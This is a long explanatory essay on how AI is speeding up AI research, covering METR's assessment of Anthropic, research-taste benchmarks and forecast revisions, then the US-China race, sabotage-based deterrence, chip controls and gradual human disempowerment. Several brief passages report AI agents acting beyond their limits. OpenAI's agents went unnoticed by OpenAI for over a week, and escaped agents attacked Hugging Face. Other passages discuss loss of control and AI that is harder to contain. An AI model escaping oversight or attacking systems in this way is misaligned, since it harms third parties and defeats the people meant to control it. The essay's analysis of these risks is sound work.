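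Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

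Controlled experiments, by contrast, can understate the speed-up. In February 2026 METR reported that its measured speed-up for software developers was probably too low, because the study missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably some of the most enthusiastic AI users.

Research involves more than writing code, and Anthropic's evidence on the rest is mixed. Claude is extremely good at pursuing a goal someone else has set. When asked to speed up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible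 results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and how to score the results, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

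Less is publicly known about OpenAI. In December 2025 it described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In September 2026 it published an account of how its own research had sped up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites that account and one from Anthropic as reports that AI is automating a large amount of AI research inside the leading companies.

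### An outside estimate, mostly redacted

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

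METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so it is narrower than the claim in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

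The published estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. The difference could mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

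A company could also improve its models faster by buying more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose the redactions, so this is better than having only the company's word. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning or test the unreleased models. Those models matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence from public models alone is compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no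 other change in pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval cannot settle whether it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR more cautiously judged that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning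 threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Even a firm figure of two would not show that the loop can sustain itself. When AI first joins a research team, it adds to *R* and growth rises, but this could be a one-time increase. To know whether λ exceeds β, researchers would have to see how growth changes over several more doublings.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

Now that AI writes code so cheaply, chips for experiments are scarcer than code, so a lab gains a lot from choosing its experiments well. Researchers call this skill "taste", and Anthropic said in June that people were still better at it than AI.

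Jaffe and Sherburn tested it on eight open-ended problems, including selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiment on a single AI chip and reported the result. Each run was limited to 40 hours of chip time and five days overall. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to attempt the problems under the same conditions.

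The main measure was how much chip time a model needed to match an expert's score. If the best expert on a problem used 20 hours of chip time and the model matched the score in 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since.

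This comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each problem but averaged each model's six runs. Opus 5.5 also cost far less, at $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert.

But the quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. This gives some support to Thorstad's point that large gains in efficiency can bring much smaller gains in what people want. The problems were also tidier than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by roughly half, though four problems were too few for a statistically significant result.

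AI systems may also lack originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the AI solutions against the research literature and found none with a new component. The human solutions had none either. Most of them combined published methods, so the experiment cannot show whether experts would beat AI on a problem that required a new idea. But Anthropic argues that such ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

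AI also still has trouble finishing whole projects. In spring 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, found that its best agent completed only 3% of a set of hard research tasks perfectly, from idea to written report, though it often got 60–70% of the steps right.

Jaffe and Sherburn used their result to ask whether the loop could sustain itself. An earlier economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues suggested that it could not yet, because AI's effect on research effort was about 0.09 per point on a scale of general AI capability and would have to exceed 0.154. That estimate left out taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added it, the loop became self-sustaining for most plausible values of the return to better researchers, which is also uncertain. This assumes that AI directs every experiment and that a lab spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes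 to people, the loop sustains itself only for the upper half of those plausible values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

### How the forecasts moved back to 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, a company fully automates coding early in 2027 and AI reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

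For a while, progress was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change.

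METR's assessment of Anthropic then prompted a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Progress was also five months ahead of the scenario, though only on this measure.

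The group's next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

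They checked this with several methods. Fitting their full model to METR's estimate gave a median date of February 2027, extending recent trends in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. If Anthropic's acceleration is really 1.3 times, which METR would not find surprising, much of the case for 2027 no longer holds.

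In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the dates should move closer but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in acceleration can shift an exponential forecast a lot, and thinks some people are overreacting to one set of measurements. The worked example supports him, since two doublings were barely enough to tell an explosion from a slowdown.

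### Testing and checking

If AI makes ideas and code easy to produce, testing and checking should start to limit the pace of research. This may already be happening at Anthropic, which says its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue and that human code review has become a bottleneck. Research could still be much faster while the backlog grows, though, because someone who tests twice as many ideas may also have five times as many waiting.

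The 2026 evidence is strongest against the objection that AI can write code but cannot judge which experiments are worth running. TasteVal shows that AI can now match experts at this judgment on small, well-defined problems. The evidence against the objection that ideas are running out is weaker. METR saw no strong diminishing returns or other obstacles that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

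Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained growth has not been met, because one fast year is the kind of short burst he had in mind. His point about physical limits also holds, but it matters more to the singularity hypothesis than to the risk of catastrophe. Software could become 32 times better in five doublings, and that might be enough to make AI agents much harder to contain even if growth then stopped.

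Human checking also still slows AI development, but companies can choose to remove it. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. A company that let AI approve everything would move faster than one that waited for people to read the code, but it would have fewer people who could notice that a new model had inherited something dangerous from the one that built it.

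## Why do governments treat AI as a strategic risk?

A country that came second in developing jet engines could buy or copy them a few years later. Some governments fear that AI will be different, because the leader might improve its AI so quickly that nobody could catch up. That would be a strategic risk even if every model did exactly what its makers wanted. The fear itself also gives each country a reason to develop AI less carefully than it would without a rival.

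### How a short lead could become decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed their power and water systems all at once, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could prevent that retaliation too. AI might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's missiles, or make a missile defence good enough to stop them. The rival's survival would then depend on the leading country's goodwill. A regime with a strategic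 monopoly would also have no opponent of similar strength, which is one of the main conditions for lock-in.

Recursive self-improvement could turn a modest lead into a huge one. Suppose two countries both follow the fast case in the earlier table of doublings, and the second starts nine months late. When it starts, the leader's software is about three times as good. Eighteen months later, the leader has completed ten doublings and the follower only four, so the leader's software is about 60 times as good, even though the follower is still nine months behind. If every doubling took six months, the leader's software would stay 2.8 times as good.

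Better software does not automatically give a country military power. A country that worked out how to track submarines would still have to put sensors in the oceans, and new weapons need factories and testing. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe during those years. But some advantages need very little hardware. A government could exploit a new weakness in encryption almost immediately, which helps explain the NSA's interest in what AI companies found this autumn.

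### The logic of a race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or to pace their AI development. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American score first.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China paces its AI development, the United States scores 3 by pacing its own and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. The United States scores higher by racing in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both countries therefore race and score 2, although both would score 3 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to pace would not last, because each side would gain by breaking it. The same pressure encourages developers to skimp on safety checks, since the other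 side may catch up during a month spent checking a model for hidden dangers.

Now suppose that racing endangers everyone, because a country that rushes might lose control of its AI, and that this lowers the lone racer's score from 4 to 2.5. If China paces, the United States now does better by pacing too, scoring 3 instead of 2.5. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, scoring 2 instead of 1. Mutual pacing is now stable, but so is mutual racing.

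Each country's choice now depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pace. If the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that China will pace, pacing is worth 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2 on average and racing is worth 2.5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.3, so it races. At 70%, pacing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.35, so it paces. The choice switches at two-thirds. Inspections that raised each side's confidence from 60% to 70% could therefore end the race, even if neither country's preferences changed.

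The score of 2.5 also depends on how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than losing. If a government scores a disaster at 0, racing alone becomes worse than mutual pacing only when the chance of disaster exceeds 25%. If it scores a disaster at −100, a chance of about 1% is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will reason more like the first government. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think a race could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the risk of igniting the atmosphere to be below three in a million.

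The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If American leaders think it is negligible, they are still playing the first game and will race. Chinese leaders who take the danger seriously will also race if they expect the Americans to.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a disaster caused by one country racing alone would also hit the country that held back. If the danger lowers every score by the same proportion whenever either country races, the tipping point falls from 67% to about 56%. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since holding back would not protect it from the rival's accident.

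The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has studied the race to build artificial general intelligence as a game between two countries. According to a summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, RAND found that under most realistic assumptions each country did better by racing, whatever the other did. Cooperation could fail without verification even when the risks far exceeded the benefit of being first.

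### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a voluntary halt to hold, because armed forces want the abilities that would motivate it, such as hacking, and each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, because China could see the site by satellite and would have strong reason to attack before the project succeeded.

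"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that governments will deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage such projects. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage because a country that controlled a superintelligence would have them at its mercy, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. A government that understood its rivals' motives would not make an all-out bid for dominance.

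The threats form a ladder of increasing severity:

1. A government spies on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. It steals model weights or secretly corrupts a training run.
3. It openly hacks data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. It attacks those sites physically.
5. It widens the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and that a government could not realistically protect its AI project. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

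"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that governments should now try to make it safer. It proposes that they agree on what each step on the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. An AI system might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a project complied, without revealing the company's secrets.

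### Would the threat work?

RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the proposal, and other analysts have examined it since. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on whether each side can see what the other is doing. A missile launch is obvious within minutes, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model, and a better algorithm may produce no visible change. Even OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its own agents were doing in July.

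Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could learn enough about rivals' AI projects by spying, because one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let them watch most AI companies. That may be true today, but they also want companies to guard model weights much better to keep them from terrorists, and better security would make it harder for rival governments to spy.

Governments would also need to agree on when a project had become too dangerous to tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that assists researchers from "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research itself. They say that running such a process at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because AI has been taking over research work gradually. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not determine whether progress there had doubled.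 A foreign intelligence agency would probably have less information and might have to decide whether to attack.

This uncertainty creates a risk of escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when a rival threatened to overtake them. A country relying on nuclear deterrence can wait, because its submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate, but under MAIM a country that waits too long may lose its chance to act, so even a doubtful report could give it a reason to strike early. Agreed rules might keep the first attack small, but the conflict could still escalate if the country under attack didn't believe that the attacker meant to stop there.

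Secret sabotage may also fail as a deterrent, because training runs often go wrong by themselves and a victim might mistake an attack for an ordinary bug. The attack would still slow the project, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it.

It is also unclear whether governments would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built their weapons. Their other precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm, damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, but Iran continued its programme.

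IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on great powers fearing for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence. A government that thought superintelligence unrealistic would be unlikely to risk a war to prevent it. MAIM therefore explains well why a secret rush for dominance would be dangerous, but it is less convincing as a plan for keeping the peace.

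### Chips, data centres and copied models

So far the United States has mainly tried to protect its lead by restricting the sale of advanced chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop them from evading the restrictions this way.

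The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials worried that buyers there might pass them on. Many American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

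*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's plentiful electricity for AI as its advantage, but China has far fewer good chips than the US. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI use satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

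Two sites are too few to compare two countries, but chip production supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at three to six months, growing to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says the gap could be as much as nine months. Parekh attributes China's success to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November the US government and American AI companies moved against all three. The Chinese company Moonshot expects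 the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Distillation is the most disputed of the three. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as standard practice. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for China's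 progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If Chinese models are close behind mainly because they learn from American ones, the new restrictions on access could widen the gap considerably. The gap will widen less if Chinese researchers have mostly found ways to do more with fewer chips.

A larger lead could make AI development safer, since a company nine months ahead has more time for testing than one a month ahead. But it doesn't have to use the time that way. Chinese officials may also see the restrictions as an attempt to gain the kind of decisive advantage they would most want to prevent.

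### What Trump says

President Trump's position changed several times during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the task force's name does not mean the government expects machines to surpass people.

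In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November, he told other leaders at a summit in Shenzhen, China, that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi Jinping's call to keep the technology under human control.

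Trump no longer dismisses the subject, and a task force suggests that officials see something to prepare for. But his condition for accepting guardrails is still about not falling behind. In the game above, a player who thinks the main danger is being the only one to slow down would reason the same way.

### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials were preparing for some of the same dangers before the American warnings of September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the government's AI safety framework includes a warning that AI may begin to accelerate its own development.

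In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that went further, describing an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might come to pursue aims that people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no Chinese publication of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk.

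The essay did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are also pursuing the kind of AI it warns about. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If the Chinese government thinks the same way, it may have less reason than Hendrycks and colleagues assume to race for a strategic monopoly or to sabotage an American bid for one.

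### What the two governments have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

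After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". Under one of them, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, a human should always be involved in major military decisions, and AI should not be able to launch a major operation alone. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect this agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to jacquesthibs, China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

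These steps are modest, but an incident channel could be useful. If agents escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American one, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, officials could find out whether the attack was an accident before they treated it as an act of war. But a channel does not let either country check what the other is building, so it does not provide the kind of trust that mutual pacing depends on.

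### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Activists say armed drones have already done this in a few conflicts, though armed forces do not yet use autonomous weapons widely. One danger is speed, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of drone fleets that retaliate automatically. A country that insists on human approval may also fear losing to one that does not, so the incentives resemble those in the race between AI developers.

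Countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two more years drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement does not commit anyone to binding rules. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, which both want more freedom to develop these weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

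The American position in Geneva is compatible with what Bessent described a day earlier, because a government can promise to keep people in charge of major operations while letting drones choose their own targets within those operations. Inspectors would find even that limited promise hard to check, because a software update could remove the requirement for human permission from a drone.

### Do leads last, and does talk of a race create one?

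One objection to the whole argument is that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a decisive lead. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite an enormous disadvantage in chips. Researchers change jobs, spies steal secrets, and competitors often reach the same result independently. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography at about the same time. If this continues, a leader might profit from being a few months ahead but never gain a strategic monopoly.

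The record so far supports this objection, but it comes from a period when companies sold access to most of their best models. If the leading companies kept their most capable systems for their own research, rivals could not distill them and would lose one of the main ways they have kept up. A short delay is also reassuring only if progress does not speed up too much. In the accelerating example above, the follower never fell more than nine months behind, yet the leader's software became 60 times as good.

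Fast diffusion would make domination by one country less likely, but it would also put powerful hacking and biological tools in more hands, and a pacing agreement would have to include more participants.

Other critics say that describing AI as a race helps create one. The game shows how this could happen. If American officials keep saying they must win, Chinese officials will become less confident that the United States would honour an agreement to pace. Once their confidence falls below two-thirds, they race, and the Americans appear to have been right about them. Thorbecke argues that both countries should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, however, predicts that the race will intensify as part of a wider rivalry between the two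 countries.

The rivalry would exist even without the rhetoric, since companies compete for customers and armed forces want better weapons. But governments have misjudged a race before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful and the United States was ahead. The United States went on to build about a thousand more missiles. Satellite photographs can't show how capable an unreleased AI model is, so a similar mistake about AI could take much longer to discover.

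## Could economic dependence on AI become permanent?

The rivalry that makes governments build AI quickly also gives companies and public services a reason to rely on it, because an organisation that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. This could harm people in three ways:

- **Rapid job loss:** AI replaces workers faster than they can find other work.
- **Concentration:** a small number of people receive most of the income from AI and gain political power with it.
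- **Dependence:** people can no longer do without AI systems, so they cannot refuse whatever terms come with them.

A country could suffer job loss, concentrated wealth or dependence on AI without suffering the other two. It might lose half its office jobs but share the proceeds generously, or keep everyone employed while every hospital and ministry relied on the same two AI companies. Job loss is probably the easiest to reverse. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the country returned to full employment within ten years. Concentrated wealth is harder to undo, because rich people can use their money to resist higher taxes. Dependence could become permanent if people also lost the means to change the systems they relied on.

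### How people could gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI escaping or seizing power. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people can steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs someone to staff the secret police. This need may matter more than voting, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

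Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies replace their staff because their competitors do. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. As wages shrink, people have less influence over what the economy produces. Consumer spending is currently about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get their money by working.

The government then collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less to gain from good schools and healthy citizens. If it also automates the police and the army, it no longer has to worry that officers and soldiers will refuse orders. Culture may change too, because AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that ruins its followers, which in the past tended to die out with them.

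These losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising against limits on it, much as the tobacco industry did against limits on smoking. Even a sensible remedy, such as taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, can weaken people's position by making them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires a misaligned AI, since every system could be doing what its operator asked. They conclude that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for preventing this.

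The argument describes incentives but gives no probability that they will prevail. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is substantial because AI development needs power stations, chip factories and political permission, which a society in upheaval might fail to supply. However, relative disempowerment could happen while prosperity is rising, when few people would be trying to stop it.

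### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. Some countries, known as rentier states, live mainly on income from a natural resource. Their governments can fund themselves without a productive population, so they have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to have the same incentives.

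The examples used to support this argument show that outcomes can vary widely among resource-rich countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Norway did better than either, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

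The Intelligence Curse attributes Norway's success to the strong democracy and honest civil service it had before it found oil. It also cites research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Oman's rulers seem to have built a welfare state partly because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from an AI-funded autocracy, which could use surveillance and armed drones to prevent a revolt.

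The history of oil therefore gives existing democracies some grounds for hope. But AI might remove two limits that oil states face. They still need people to run their ministries and guard their palaces, and their oil will eventually run out.

The comparison with oil may also be too pessimistic because AI companies undercut one another every few months with better models at lower prices, which oil producers can't do with oil. If this competition continues, much of the benefit will go to customers through lower prices, leaving less easy income for a government or company to live on. Some of that income might instead go to whoever owns the chips, land and power stations.

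### What has happened to jobs so far

If AI is starting to replace people, the effects should appear first in the jobs it does best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for these effects in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, while employment in other occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022).

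Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay showed little sign of adjusting. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss across the economy, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also predate ChatGPT.

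Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not gives better evidence of whether AI is the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, updated May 2026) compared them using the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate AI into its work. After six quarters, junior employment at those firms was about 9% lower relative to other firms, according to HCAMag's *The entry-level job is disappearing*, while senior employment continued to rise.

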